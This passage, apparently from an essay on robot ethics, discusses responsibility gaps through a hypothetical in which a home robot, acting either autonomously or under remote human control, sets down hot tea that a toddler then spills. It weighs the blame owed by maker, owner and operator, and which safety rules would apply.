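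The experiment is less informative about responsibility gaps. Participants could blame the robot, but the questions didn't mention its makers or the mining company. Someone who gave the robot 40 points may have been blaming its programmers. To find out, researchers would have to let people divide the blame among everyone involved.

### One injury under two kinds of control

Suppose a home robot takes tea to a woman's sleeping father and gently sets the mug on a low table. A neighbor's toddler then pulls the mug over and scalds himself.

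If the robot was working by itself, the maker bears the most responsibility. It sold a machine that could carry boiling water but couldn't reliably detect who might reach it, and carrying tea near small children obviously risks scalding them. The owner may share the blame if she knew the child was there and the maker had clearly warned her. She is much less to blame if she could see that the toddler was in another room when she gave the order. Her father was asleep and could hardly have done anything.

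Now suppose a company employee was steering the robot remotely, as in 1X's Expert Mode. There seems to be no responsibility gap, since a person put the mug down this time, but the blurring that protects people's privacy may have hidden the toddler's outstretched arm from him. He may also have been working with a delay of a few hundred milliseconds while another session waited. He is to blame if he could see the child clearly, but if he couldn't, the company that designed his view of the room has more to answer for than he does.

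Control can also be mixed. The employee might choose the table while the robot's software picks the exact spot, or the connection might drop as the arm comes down. Nobody can settle who did what without a record of the commands and of what the employee saw. Tsipursky asks for something similar for robotaxis: remote helpers with defined powers, a log of what they authorize, and a quick way to withdraw their authority.

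In both versions the robot was slow and gentle, so it would have complied with a safety rule that limited only its speed and force. It would have broken a rule against leaving hot drinks where a child can reach them, and that rule would apply equally to the software and to the employee. Neither rule covers what the robot should do when the old man wants his tea within reach and the toddler is sitting beside him. Someone has to decide in advance that protecting the child from burns matters more than the man's convenience, and the toddler's parents have as much interest in that decision as the woman who bought the robot.
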